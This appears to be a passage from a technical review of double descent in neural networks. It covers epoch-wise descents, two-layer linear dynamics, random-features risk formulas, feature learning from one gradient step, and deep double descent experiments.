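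For isotropic inputs, no combination of step size and penalty beats ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty. The step can help if the inputs have extra variance along one direction and β* has a large enough component ρ along it. With n/d = 0.2 and a variance of 11 in that direction, against 1 in all others, the step provably helps when ρ²/σ² is between 0.13 and 0.48. Simulations with 1,000 samples in 5,000 dimensions agreed with the formulas. The result applies to a ridge fit on features from an infinitely wide network, so it shows when early feature learning helps for different kinds of data, but not how the benefit depends on h.

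## Two descents in one training run

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again during a single training run, while the network and dataset stay the same. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Nakkiran and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2019. They conjectured that a model's effective complexity grows with training time, so that a long run crosses an interpolation threshold much as a widening network does. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) argue instead, in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, that parts of the model learn at different speeds and overfit at different times, and that their errors add up. Even one-layer regression can produce the effect.

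### A U-shaped curve for every direction

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved one-layer regression for every moment of training. Take one of the perpendicular directions along which the training inputs vary, with singular value s and true coefficient c. Under gradient flow from zero, the squared error of the fitted coefficient at time t, averaged over label noise, is

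c² e^(−2s²t) + (σ²/s²)(1 − e^(−s²t))².

During training, the first term, which is the signal not yet learned, shrinks, while the second, which is the noise fitted by the coefficient, grows towards σ²/s². Their sum is lowest at t = ln(1 + c²s²/σ²)/s² and rises afterwards. Directions with small singular values are learned last and end up with the most noise.

With isotropic inputs, the singular values fill a continuous range, so the separate curves merge into one. Advani and Saxe's plots show test error falling once and then rising once, with the largest rise at n = d.

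A second descent needs directions that learn on clearly different timescales. Heckel and Yilmaz take n much larger than d, so that the training inputs vary along direction i almost exactly as much as new inputs do, with variance vᵢ. If we divide the loss by n and take small steps, direction i contributes

vᵢβ*ᵢ² e^(−2vᵢt) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−vᵢt))²

to the risk. Their example has two directions, one with variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, the other with variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10. Both carry the same amount of signal, 2.25, but the second learns 44 times more slowly. With σ²/n = 1.5, the formula gives the following.

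| Time | Fast direction | Slow direction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.15 | 3.06 |
| 3.5 | 1.41 | 1.93 | 3.34 |
| 41 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| infinite | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The fast direction produces the first descent and the rise, and the slow direction produces the second descent. This model has two coefficients and far more samples than that, so it never gets near an interpolation threshold. Its double descent therefore counts against the complexity conjecture as a general explanation. Heckel and Yilmaz also found that the variance of a convolutional network kept growing throughout training, whereas in the usual account of double descent in model size, variance rises and then falls.

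Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached the same explanation with the replica method. Their linear model has two groups of features at different scales. They track how well the fitted coefficients align with the true ones, and the length of the fitted vector, over time. If the slow features are too slow to be learned during training, the model stays at an overfitted point. Otherwise it passes close to that point and then moves on to a better one. In their main example the scales differ by a factor of 100. Training speed is proportional to the square of the scale in their formulas, so the fast features train 10,000 times faster, not 100 times as the paper states.

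The risk can descend twice even without label noise. Until training reaches the slow features, their share of the signal acts like extra noise on the fast ones, just as the signal lost by a narrow random layer does. Suppose n = 2d, half the features are fast and half are extremely slow, and each half carries half the signal. With noiseless labels and r² = 1, the risk falls from 1 to about 0.62, rises to 0.67 as the fast features overfit, and eventually falls to zero.

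A frozen random first layer replaces the inputs with hidden values, so the same reasoning applies to it. In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris calculated the full time course of training for this network, with or without an activation function. At h = n, the error first dips and then takes a long time to reach its peak, because the directions with tiny singular values, which cause the peak, are also the slowest to learn. In some settings, they also found a second descent during training, after a long bump in the error.

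### When both layers learn

In one-layer regression only the variance of the inputs sets the speed of learning. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards understanding epoch-wise double descent in two-layer linear neural networks*, asked what else matters once both layers learn. Their network has several outputs and computes Mx, where M = AW. They assume that the matrices XᵀX/n and YᵀX/n pick out the same input directions, so that two numbers describe direction i:

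- λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along it (an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, not a ridge penalty);
- σᵢ is the matching singular value of YᵀX/n, which measures how strongly inputs and labels vary together. It is the sᵢ of the section on narrow hidden layers, and it is not the noise level σ.

The starting weights link each input direction to one output direction through a hidden direction of its own, perpendicular to all the others. Let w be the strength of the first-layer link, a that of the second-layer link, and z = aw the resulting strength in M. If the two layers have learning rates η₁ and η₂, gradient flow gives

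dw/dt = η₁a(σᵢ − λᵢz),

da/dt = η₂w(σᵢ − λᵢz).

No other direction appears in these equations, so each z evolves independently. By the product rule,

dz/dt = (η₁a² + η₂w²)(σᵢ − λᵢz).

To eliminate a and w, note that η₁a² and η₂w² grow at exactly the same rate. Their difference γ = η₂w² − η₁a² is therefore constant. The square of their sum equals the square of their difference plus four times their product, which is γ² + 4η₁η₂z². Writing η for √(η₁η₂), we get

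dz/dt = √(γ² + 4η²z²)(σᵢ − λᵢz).

Here γ is the imbalance between the layers and η is their combined learning rate. The diagonal network's equation contains a square root of the same form. Training ends at z = σᵢ/λᵢ, the least-squares value.

That final value is not the true strength z̄ᵢ, because σᵢ contains noise as well as signal:

σᵢ = λᵢz̄ᵢ + √λᵢ eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the part of the label noise that falls on this direction, of order σ/√n. Olmin and Lindsten define an overfitting parameter ρᵢ as the fraction of the final strength that is due to noise. If ρᵢ = 0, training ends at the truth. If ρᵢ = 1, there was nothing to learn.

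### Exponential and sigmoidal learning

Freezing the first layer means η₁ = 0, so η = 0 and the equation becomes dz/dt = |γ|(σᵢ − λᵢz), which is one-layer regression. The strength approaches its final value exponentially at the rate |γ|λᵢ, and σᵢ affects only that final value.

For balanced layers γ = 0, and a positive z follows

dz/dt = 2ηz(σᵢ − λᵢz).

This is the logistic equation again, and its solution is a sigmoid with an initial plateau. Its exponential rate is 2ησᵢ, so the strength of the input–output relation now determines the speed of convergence. Between these limits, z converges at the rate √(γ²λᵢ² + 4η²σᵢ²).

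The balanced solution goes back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They worked with whitened inputs and introduced the decoupled starting weights, the conserved difference between the layers and the rule that learning time is roughly proportional to 1/σᵢ. In a simulation with 32 input patterns and 1,000 outputs, networks that started from small random weights rather than decoupled ones followed the predicted curves fairly well, with some delay while the directions competed for hidden units. A network with a tanh activation function also followed the curves fairly well, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the task.

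*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) derives test error curves from these training curves. In its model, the true map has low rank and the inputs are whitened. With d inputs and p outputs, the noise is scaled so that its own singular values lie between 1 − √(p/d) and 1 + √(p/d). A true direction weaker than (p/d)^(1/4) cannot be distinguished from the noise. A stronger one can be detected, but the noise inflates its strength and tilts it away from the true direction. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, a true strength of 3 appears in the data as 3.25, while the best strength for prediction along the tilted direction is 2.75. As the network learns this direction, the test error falls to 0.16 of the error from predicting zero. If training continues until the network has also learned all the noise, this ratio rises to about 5.6.

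The hidden width barely affects the lowest point of the curve, provided the network is wide enough to represent the true map. Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that a useful bound on test error must account for the task's structure as well as the network's size.

Their formulas also allow a second descent, even with whitened inputs. If the true map has strengths 3 and 2 and the starting weights are extremely small, the error falls to 0.42, rises to 0.44 as the first direction overshoots, falls to 0.23 as the network learns the second direction, then rises as it learns the noise. A one-layer network cannot produce a second descent with whitened inputs, because it learns all directions at the same rate.

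### What a second descent requires

Olmin and Lindsten approximate the test error, up to a constant, by

½ Σ λᵢ(z̄ᵢ − zᵢ(t))².

Each term falls steadily, rises steadily or traces a single U, so a double descent can come only from adding several terms. For this to happen, at least one term's curve must have an inflection point between the earliest and the latest of the terms' minima. An inflection point is where a curve switches between bending upwards (convex) and bending downwards (concave).

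The sum of the terms can have an extra peak only if at least one term has an inflection point between the earliest and latest of their minima. All the terms fall before that interval and rise after it, so any extra peak must lie within it. Each term is convex at its own minimum. If none had an inflection point in the interval, all of them would be convex throughout it, and a sum of convex curves has no peak.

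When there are two directions and the first reaches its minimum error before the second, the condition can be met in two ways. One is that the first direction has overfitted and its error is levelling off while the second is still improving. The other is that the second direction is still leaving its initial plateau when the first begins to overfit. This second case is possible only if the first layer also learns, because a one-layer network follows an exponential curve, which is steepest at the start and so has no initial plateau.

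For one trained layer started at zero, the condition takes a simple form. The factor x = e^(−|γ|λᵢt) shrinks from 1 to 0, and the error of a direction is proportional to (x − ρᵢ)². It reaches its minimum at x = ρᵢ and its inflection point at x = ρᵢ/2. The first direction's inflection point must come before the second direction's minimum, which requires

λ₁/λ₂ ≥ ln(2/ρ₁)/ln(1/ρ₂).

With ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.386/0.223, or about 6.2, so the first direction must have at least 6.2 times the input variance of the second. The singular values σᵢ do not appear in the inequality.

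This ratio is necessary but not sufficient. If σ₁ = σ₂ and there is one direction of each kind, the error formula gives no second descent at any ratio, because the second direction improves too fast for the first one's overfitting to show in the total error. With nine copies of the first direction, a second descent appears once the ratio reaches about 28.

### Ten weights

Olmin and Lindsten simulated their equation with ten such strengths, or weights, in two groups with these overfitting parameters. Every weight started at 0.01. They set λ to 1, and σ to 2.5 except where they varied it. They compared one trained layer, balanced layers and an intermediate case.

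| What they raised | One layer trained | Intermediate | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ of the nine weights with ρ = 0.5 | second descent | second descent | second descent |
| σ of the one weight with ρ = 0.5 | none | second descent | second descent |

The groups had to be unequal because otherwise one group's error dominated the sum and hid the effect. In the first row, the second descent seemed to appear at a smaller λ when the imbalance γ was larger.

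The second row shows no second descent because, when all the input variances are equal and only one layer learns, every term in the error depends on the same factor x. The total error is then exactly quadratic in x, so it has only one minimum, whatever the singular values are. In the balanced network, each weight learns on its own timescale, and the formulas give a second descent once the larger σ is a little over three times the smaller. With these settings, the second descent is much shallower than the rise before it.

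A second trained layer adds a cause of epoch-wise double descent that one-layer regression lacks. In the balanced case, the input variances don't affect the convergence rate, but they still determine how far a weight has to grow and how much its error counts.

### How special the assumptions are

Real data rarely satisfy the alignment assumption, since label noise alone is enough to turn the singular vectors of YᵀX/n away from the directions in which the inputs vary. The result also assumes that the starting weights match those vectors. With one output, these assumptions allow only one active weight, which rules out a double descent, so the result concerns networks with several outputs. Advani and Saxe treated the single-output case without assuming alignment. When the weights start small, the second layer scales the learning speed of every input direction by the same factor, and the directions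 learn in the same order as in one-layer regression.

Olmin and Lindsten's error formula also assumes that the sample covariance of the inputs is close to the true one. This requires many more samples than input dimensions, so the formula does not cover the region around n = d, where the largest peaks occur, or show how a rise during training interacts with the interpolation peak. Olmin and Lindsten leave open what happens when the directions influence one another, but suspect that this could produce new kinds of double descent.

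### Changing the layers' step sizes

If mismatched speeds cause the second descent, matching them should remove it. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, in linear regression, the best step sizes make every direction reach its minimum at the same time. In the two-direction example above, these step sizes lower the best risk from 2.40 to 1.80.

They then tried the idea on nonlinear networks, where they adjusted the step sizes of whole layers because single directions are hard to isolate. The first was a two-layer network with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. They trained it on noiseless data from a linear model whose input variances decay geometrically. With a step size of 0.00008 in both layers, the test error fell twice. Cutting the second layer's step size to 0.000001 removed the second descent and lowered the error.

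The same remedy worked on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. Reducing the step size of the last layer in a five-layer convolutional network, and of the later half of the layers in ResNet-18, eliminated the double descent and improved the best error reached during training.

These interventions are better evidence than a resemblance between curves, but they support a slightly different mechanism from the linear one. In Olmin and Lindsten's network, the overlapping curves belong to directions in the data, and every direction uses both layers. Heckel and Yilmaz attribute the curves in nonlinear networks to different layers, and argue that the last layer learns too fast. They support this with an upper bound on the error of extremely wide two-layer networks. The bound has two descents, but that does not prove that the error does.

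Other experiments are consistent with the general idea but don't establish the mechanism. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that a network's hidden features deteriorated while its test accuracy was falling, and that the double descent vanished without label noise. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found two descents when the classes of collision events had their natural, unequal frequencies, but not when they were balanced. The paper suggests that imbalance may change how fast the network learns individual features. But the unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class balance.

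### When to stop training

Early stopping means ending training when the error on held-out data is lowest. It works very well with isotropic inputs. Advani and Saxe found that, for a signal five times as strong as the noise, it performed within 3% of the best ridge penalty, which no other method can beat in their setting. Early stopping requires small starting weights, because stopping early leaves the network closer to where it began. In a wide network with several outputs, it can also limit rank.

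Bodin and Macris show that, when the first layer is frozen, early stopping also prevents the peak in test error across widths. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be one reason studies of ever larger language models generally show no double descent.

It is hard to know which minimum to stop at. In the two-direction example, stopping at the first rise gives a risk of 3.06, while training much longer brings it down to 2.40. Pezeshki and colleagues warn that early stopping can keep a model from reaching its full potential in this way. In the balanced ten-weight example, however, the first minimum is by far the lower one. The safe procedure is to train well past the first rise and keep the weights from the best point, though this requires a longer run.

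When directions learn at different speeds, no single stopping time is best for all of them. Lampinen and Ganguli describe an alternative for their model that doesn't use gradient descent. It computes the singular values of the data, shrinks each one to its own best strength, and discards those that look like noise. For true strengths of 3 and 2, the error is 0.21, compared with 0.23 for early stopping from tiny initial weights.

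A single ridge penalty involves a similar compromise. In *Regularization-wise double descent*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) found that test error can also fall, rise and fall again as the penalty weakens. In linear regression, stopping at time t is exactly equivalent to a ridge penalty only if each direction has its own penalty, proportional to vᵢ/(e^(vᵢt) − 1). With one penalty for all directions, the two methods produce different curves. In a two-layer ReLU network, for instance, Yilmaz and Heckel saw two descents as the penalty weakened but only one during unpenalised training.

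## What changes when an activation function is added

With an activation function φ, the two-layer network computes

f(x) = aᵀφ(Wx).

A two-layer network with an activation function can represent functions that no linear network can, but in the proportional limit it often fails to learn them. When W is random, or has moved only a little from a random start, the network has the same risk as a linear model with noisy hidden units, so many of the linear results still hold in modified form.

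### Why a random nonlinear unit behaves like a noisy linear one

In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) solved the network with a frozen random first layer and a second layer trained by ridge regression. Their inputs and first-layer weight vectors are uniformly distributed on spheres, which differs little from using Gaussian vectors in high dimensions. The target is a linear function β*ᵀx plus a random nonlinear function.

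A simpler model, in which each hidden unit is a noisy linear function of the input, has the same limiting risk as the network with an activation function. This correspondence is called Gaussian equivalence.

If the entries of W have variance 1/d, the input to a hidden unit, t = wᵀx, is close to a standard normal variable G.

Next, split the activation function into a constant, a linear part and a leftover:

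φ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t + φ⊥(t),

where μ₀ = E[φ(G)] and μ₁ = E[Gφ(G)]. The leftover has mean zero, is uncorrelated with t, and has variance μ⋆² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

Finally, compare two hidden units. Their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their inputs have a correlation of only about 1/√d. The leftovers have no linear part, so their correlation is of the order of the square of this, or 1/d. With d = 1,000 and the ReLU activation function, these correlations are about 0.03 and 0.0009. The first kind adds up over many units and affects the risk, while the second is too small to matter. We can therefore replace the leftovers with independent noise:

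φ(wⱼᵀx) → μ₀ + μ₁wⱼᵀx + μ⋆zⱼ,

where the zⱼ are independent standard normal variables, drawn afresh for every input.

For ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, μ₁ = 1/2 and μ⋆² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. The ratio c = μ⋆²/μ₁², which measures how noisy the units are, is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 for ReLU, about 0.07 for tanh, and zero for a linear network. An even function such as |t| has μ₁ = 0, so its units carry no linear signal.

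The two models are equivalent in risk but need not make the same predictions. Liao and Mahoney define two models as equivalent with respect to a chosen scalar quantity, such as the test error, if the difference in that quantity vanishes as the dimensions grow. In their 2026 survey, they derive such linear equivalents for nonlinear networks in two scaling regimes and extend the method from one hidden layer to several.

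### The risk with a frozen first layer

For a linear target and no explicit penalty, Mei and Montanari's formula simplifies considerably. Let k be the smaller of n/d and h/d, and let D be the smaller root of

D² − (1 + k + c)D + k = 0.

D is the factor by which the average trained network multiplies β*. If h < n, the risk is

[r²(1 − D) + σ²]/(1 − h/n) − σ².

If h > n, it is

{r²[(1 − D)² + cD²d/h] + σ²(1 − D²d/h)} / [(1 − n/h)(1 − D²d/n)] − σ².

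The first formula has the same structure as in the linear network. The lost signal, r²(1 − D), acts like label noise. When d > n, setting c = 0 recovers the linear formulas.

With r² = 1 and σ² = 1/16, the formulas give the following risks.

| h/n | Linear, d/n = 2 | ReLU, d/n = 2 | Linear, d/n = 0.5 | ReLU, d/n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.72 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 6.06 | 7.60 | 0.06 | 3.12 |
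| 1.1 | 6.19 | 7.97 | 0.06 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| infinite | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

When d/n = 2, adding an activation function changes the test error values but hardly affects the shape of the curve of test error against width. When d/n = 0.5, it creates a peak that the linear network doesn't have. A linear network with d < n cannot fit n noisy labels exactly at any width. The nonlinear part of the activation removes this limit, so a network with n nonlinear units can fit any n labels, and double descent in width no longer requires d > n.

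Without a penalty, this peak appears however slight the nonlinearity is. If the leftovers are tiny, the network still fits the noise with them by using very large second-layer weights. In that case, a small ridge penalty would suppress the peak by keeping those weights small.

The curve for d/n = 0.5 also has the classical U shape before the peak. The risk starts at 1 with no hidden units, dips to about 0.91 when h is a third of n, diverges at h = n and then falls to 0.10. A frozen linear network produces this shape only if some input directions matter more than others. Mei and Montanari present their model as the first tractable one to show every feature of double descent without an artificial mismatch between model and target, and this curve supports that claim.

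Ba and colleagues separately proved some of these results for isotropic Gaussian inputs. Averaging over label noise only, they found that the variance for h < n is σ²(h/n)/(1 − h/n) for any target function. For h > n, the variance is the solution of a pair of implicit equations and falls with width. As d/n goes to infinity, it approaches σ²/(h/n − 1), the same limit as for a linear network. They did not derive the bias at every width, but they proved that for a linear target it goes to infinity at h = n and is finite for h > n. Mei and Montanari's formula also has a peak in both the bias and the variance.

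### Activation noise as a ridge penalty

With unlimited data, a network with the noisy linear units would minimise

‖β* − μ₁Wᵀa‖² + μ⋆²‖a‖² + σ².

The middle term is a ridge penalty of strength μ⋆² on the second layer, although none was added explicitly. It arises because large second-layer weights amplify the nonlinear remainder of the activation as well as the signal. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

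With limited data and infinite width, averaging over hidden units leaves the nonlinear leftovers of two different inputs uncorrelated. They therefore only add a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which becomes μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I up to scale. Fitting the labels exactly with this kernel gives the same predictions as one-layer ridge regression with the penalty λ = c(d/n), so the network's linear part is shrunk even though its training error is zero.

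Whether this helps depends on the noise. The best penalty for one-layer regression is (d/n)σ²/r², so the activation function penalises too strongly if c is larger than σ²/r² and too weakly if c is smaller. In the table, σ²/r² is 0.06 and c is 0.36, so the penalty is too strong, and the infinitely wide ReLU network does slightly worse than the linear one. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the same ReLU network has a risk of 0.85 at d/n = 2, compared with 1.50 for the linear network and 0.78 for ridge regression with the best penalty.

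Mei and Montanari found the corresponding rule for an explicit penalty. At infinite width, the penalty helps only if the signal-to-noise ratio is below a threshold that simplifies to 1/c, or about 2.75 for ReLU. The nonlinear part of the target counts as noise in this ratio. At finite width, the penalty flattens the peak at h = n, and with the best penalty at each width, the risk falls steadily as width grows.

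The induced penalty also removes the peak in risk at n = d. With a frozen linear first layer of infinite width, the risk diverges at n = d. Adding ReLU reduces it to 0.32, for the same signal and noise as in the table. As the sample size varies, the risk with ReLU peaks only where n equals the width.

### An orthogonal first layer

Lin and Dobriban extended their results to a network with a frozen orthogonal first layer followed by an activation function. They derived the limits of the risk, bias and variance, and determined how these change with width and the ratio of dimensions to samples. Their formulas for the seven components apply only to the linear network.

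Under Gaussian equivalence, the noisy units are uncorrelated and equally strong because the rows of W are perpendicular. Each recovers a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the signal that a linear unit would, or 73% for ReLU. With h = d, an orthogonal linear layer loses none of the signal, while an orthogonal ReLU layer loses 27% of it, which again acts like label noise. With d/n = 0.5, h = d and no penalty, the orthogonal ReLU layer has a risk of 0.60, compared with 0.96 for a Gaussian ReLU layer and 0.06 for either linear layer.

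### Training the first layer from small and large starts

A linear network whose first layer is trained from zero has the same risk at every width. Ba and colleagues proved that the same is true of some nonlinear networks. They fixed the second-layer weights at random values of ±1/√h, trained W by gradient flow, and assumed isotropic Gaussian inputs and a linear target. The activation function must be smooth, monotone and Lipschitz (its slope is bounded). Its slope must also be nonzero at the origin and approach a constant exponentially fast far from the origin. The sigmoid and SoftPlus functions satisfy these conditions, but ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero.

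Ba and colleagues first show that when the starting weights are so small that the total squared size of W vanishes as the network grows, the risk approaches that of minimum-norm least squares on the raw inputs. Because many units contribute to the output, each weight vector has to grow only a little to fit the labels. The input to every unit therefore stays close to zero, where φ(t) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)t, so the network trains like a linear one apart from a constant. For ReLU, they give only a heuristic argument that the risk is independent of width, and the argument assumes symmetric data.

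The second result concerns starting weights larger than those common in practice, which put the network in the kernel regime. Ba and colleagues also assume that hidden units come in pairs whose initial outputs cancel, so the network's initial output is zero. They observed that without this pairing, the initial output acts like extra label noise, though the risk still did not depend on width.

This kernel model is also ridge regression in disguise. In high dimensions, the slopes of a random unit at two different inputs are nearly independent, but at a single input the slope is of course the same. The diagonal of the kernel matrix is therefore larger than a linear network would make it, and the effect is a penalty of λ = m(d/n), where

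m = Var[φ′(G)] / (E[φ′(G)])².

For the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped function, m is about 0.34. With the usual signal and noise, the risk at d/n = 2 is 0.59, compared with 0.56 from a very small start. At d = n, the risk is 0.31, whereas the risk from a very small start diverges. These figures come from the ridge formula. As printed, the theorem's bias term agrees with this formula, but its variance term is half the formula's, so it does not reduce to the one-layer formula when φ is linear.

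The three ways of training a nonlinear network therefore produce different peaks.

| Training | Peak at n = d | Peak at h = n |
|---|---|---|
| First layer frozen | none | bias and variance |
| First layer trained from a very small start | variance | none |
| First layer trained from a large start | none | none |

Ba and colleagues caution that this does not contradict the double descent seen in experiments. A trained first layer has about hd adjustable weights, so the network may be able to fit n labels once h is near n/d. With 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, for example, a peak at that width would lie near 100 hidden units, not 10,000. The theory cannot describe such a peak because n/d is a vanishing fraction of n in the proportional limit. The analysis also excludes the starting scales between the two extremes, where features can change substantially.

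### What a linear equivalent cannot learn

With a linear target, adding an activation function can at best match a well-tuned linear method. Its main purpose is to let the network learn nonlinear targets, but a frozen first layer prevents this when n and d are comparable. Even the best second layer can only combine the linear parts of the hidden units, and the rest looks like noise unrelated to the target.

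Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) show in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that, in the proportional limit, ridge regression on random features cannot have a lower risk than the best linear function of the input fitted with unlimited data. The same bound applies to the kernel model of a network whose weights barely move from their initial values, and to a broad class of kernels that depend only on distances or inner products. They cite earlier work showing that, for inputs on a sphere, such methods need on the order of d² samples to do better than the best linear function.

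For instance, suppose the target is erf(β*ᵀx), where β* has length 1. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 0.465, and the best linear function gives 0.040. When the number of samples is proportional to d, none of these methods achieves a risk below 0.040, however large the ratio of samples to d.

### One gradient step on the first layer

Ba and colleagues studied when training escapes this limit by taking one gradient step on W and then fitting the second layer by ridge regression on fresh samples. The target depended on x only through β*ᵀx and had a nonzero linear part.

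In a linear network, the gradient for W is always the rank-one matrix agᵀ. With an activation function, each entry is multiplied by the slope of a hidden unit at a training input. These slopes vary around an average of μ₁, but Ba and colleagues prove that in the first step the variation is negligible compared with the average. To leading order, the first step is therefore the same as in a linear network. It adds a multiple of one direction, an estimate of the linear part of the target, to every unit's weights.

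The estimate becomes visible in W only if the step is large enough. Let η be the step size, r the length of the target's linear part and F² its mean squared value. With noiseless labels, the added matrix has strength

ημ₁√(r² + F²d/n).

Once this exceeds (h/d)^(1/4), one singular value of W separates from the rest and its singular vector partly aligns with β*. Below that threshold, the new direction cannot be distinguished from the random weights.

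A gradient step size that stays fixed as the network grows changes each weight by a negligible fraction. Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds in this case, for odd activation functions and any fixed number of steps. At a given penalty, one such step always lowers the risk compared with the random features, however few samples there are. The gain grows with the step size when data are plentiful, and disappears as the width goes to infinity. But the network still cannot beat the best linear function. In simulations, the equivalence predicted the risk well early in training but could fail later.

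A step size that grows like √h changes W by as much as its own initial size, and this breaks the equivalence. The input to hidden unit j becomes roughly

κⱼβ*ᵀx + Gⱼ,

where Gⱼ comes from the initial weights and κⱼ depends on the unit's second-layer weight at the start. The units now share a common direction, so their leftovers are no longer independent noise. Averaging many units that have the same κ removes Gⱼ and leaves a nonlinear function of β*ᵀx. With the error function as activation, that average is erf(κβ*ᵀx/√3), and units with κ near √3 reproduce the target in the example above exactly. Because the initial second-layer weights are random, some units always receive a suitable κ.

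Ba and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on the risk. For that target and activation function, the bound is proportional to d/n, so with enough samples per dimension the risk falls below 0.040 and keeps falling. For a tanh target and tanh units, it also falls below the risk of the best linear function. Bhandarkar and Hanin show that in deep linear networks with isotropic inputs, by contrast, a gradient step never improves on ridge regression with the best penalty. A linear network can also find the direction β*, but this gives it no advantage over ordinary regression.

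The advantage is proved for only a few pairs of target and activation function. The bound includes 10 times the error of the best such average, so it is informative only when the activation function suits the target very well. The second layer must also be trained on fresh data, which is closer to transferring features from an earlier task than to ordinary training. The first step finds β* through the linear part of the target, so to leading order it cannot find β* when the target has no linear part, as with (β*ᵀx)² − 1.

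### Gradients when the inputs are not isotropic

Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, asked whether the rank-one gradient still appears on less idealised data. Their inputs have one direction q with extra variance n^(2ν), and the variances in the other directions may decay as a power law. Their analysis also allows other losses and non-isotropic weights.

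They find that two rank-one matrices often dominate the gradient. The first is essentially the linear network's gradient, built from the inputs and the current errors. The second points along q and comes from variation in the slopes of the hidden units, so a linear network does not have it. For smooth activation functions and suitable weights, the gradient is close to rank one when ν is below 1/4 and can have rank two when ν is between 1/4 and 1/2. With 750 samples, the extra variance along q is about 5 at ν = 1/8 and about 143 at ν = 3/8. Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,250 hidden units showed one large singular value at ν = 1/8 and two at ν = 3/8.

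Activation functions with a kink strengthen the second matrix. The slope of a ReLU unit, for example, is either 0 or 1, so when the inputs vary mostly along q, the slope depends almost entirely on the sign of the input's component along q. In the simulations, the error-driven part was much weaker with ReLU than with similar smooth functions.

The second matrix depends on the direction in which the data vary, so it helps only if that direction matters for the target. Sonthalia and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong variance along a useful direction made learning efficient. They also cite work in which the target depended only on such a direction, but gradient flow ended with weights nearly perpendicular to it. They report that learning k directions instead of one can require on the order of d^k samples, or a million for k = 2 and d = 1,000, which is far outside the proportional limit.

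## Comparison with trained deep networks

The solvable models predict that a trained deep network's test error will peak where the network can only just fit its training data, that more label noise will raise the peak, and that suitable regularisation will remove it. They also predict that width will not matter if training starts from very small weights. Experiments clearly support the peak and the effect of noise. The evidence on regularisation is mixed, and the usual experiments start from weights too large to test the prediction about width.

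### Deep double descent

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in three kinds of network that practitioners were using at the time. They varied the width of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and of a five-layer convolutional network, and trained both on small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They also trained transformers to translate between languages. To add label noise, they replaced a fixed share of the labels with random wrong ones before training. They trained the image classifiers mostly without weight decay, and for as long as 4,000 epochs with the optimiser Adam.

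| Network and data | Label noise | Peak over width | Second descent over epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | none | with Adam, not with SGD | no (SGD) |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | none | plateau | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10% to 20% | yes | yes |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | none | yes | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | none | yes | no |
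| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Transformer, translation | none added | yes | no |

The peaks without added noise fit the frozen-layer model better than the one-layer baseline. The baseline has no peak when the labels are clean, but in the frozen-layer model lost signal acts like noise and can produce one. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly treat label noise as a proxy for any mismatch between the model and the data. They point out that scrambling the labels deterministically would have the same effect as random noise if the network could not tell the two apart.

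To say where the peak should be, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure. This is the largest number of samples on which the procedure still reaches a training error of about zero:

EMC = max{n : average training error on n samples ≤ ε}.

"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al.) defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which its average training error is at most ε, and uses ε = 0.1. The paper hypothesises that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training samples, but may raise test error when the two are close. It explains the second descent over epochs by the fact that longer training raises the EMC.

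Label noise, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) and extra samples all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. The linear theory does not account for the shift from label noise. When a frozen first layer is narrower than the input, the threshold stays at h = n however noisy the labels are, so noise raises the peak without moving it. Random Fourier features, whose first layer is also frozen, matched the theory. On a dataset of clothing images, their peak followed the line where the number of features equals the number of samples.

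The shift also explains how more data can hurt performance. For the translation models, the error curve for 18,000 sentences lay mostly below the curve for 4,000, but it peaked at a larger model size. Some transformers therefore did worse with 4.5 times as much data. The effect was weaker for convolutional networks with noisy labels, where a fourfold increase in data didn't help over a range of model sizes.

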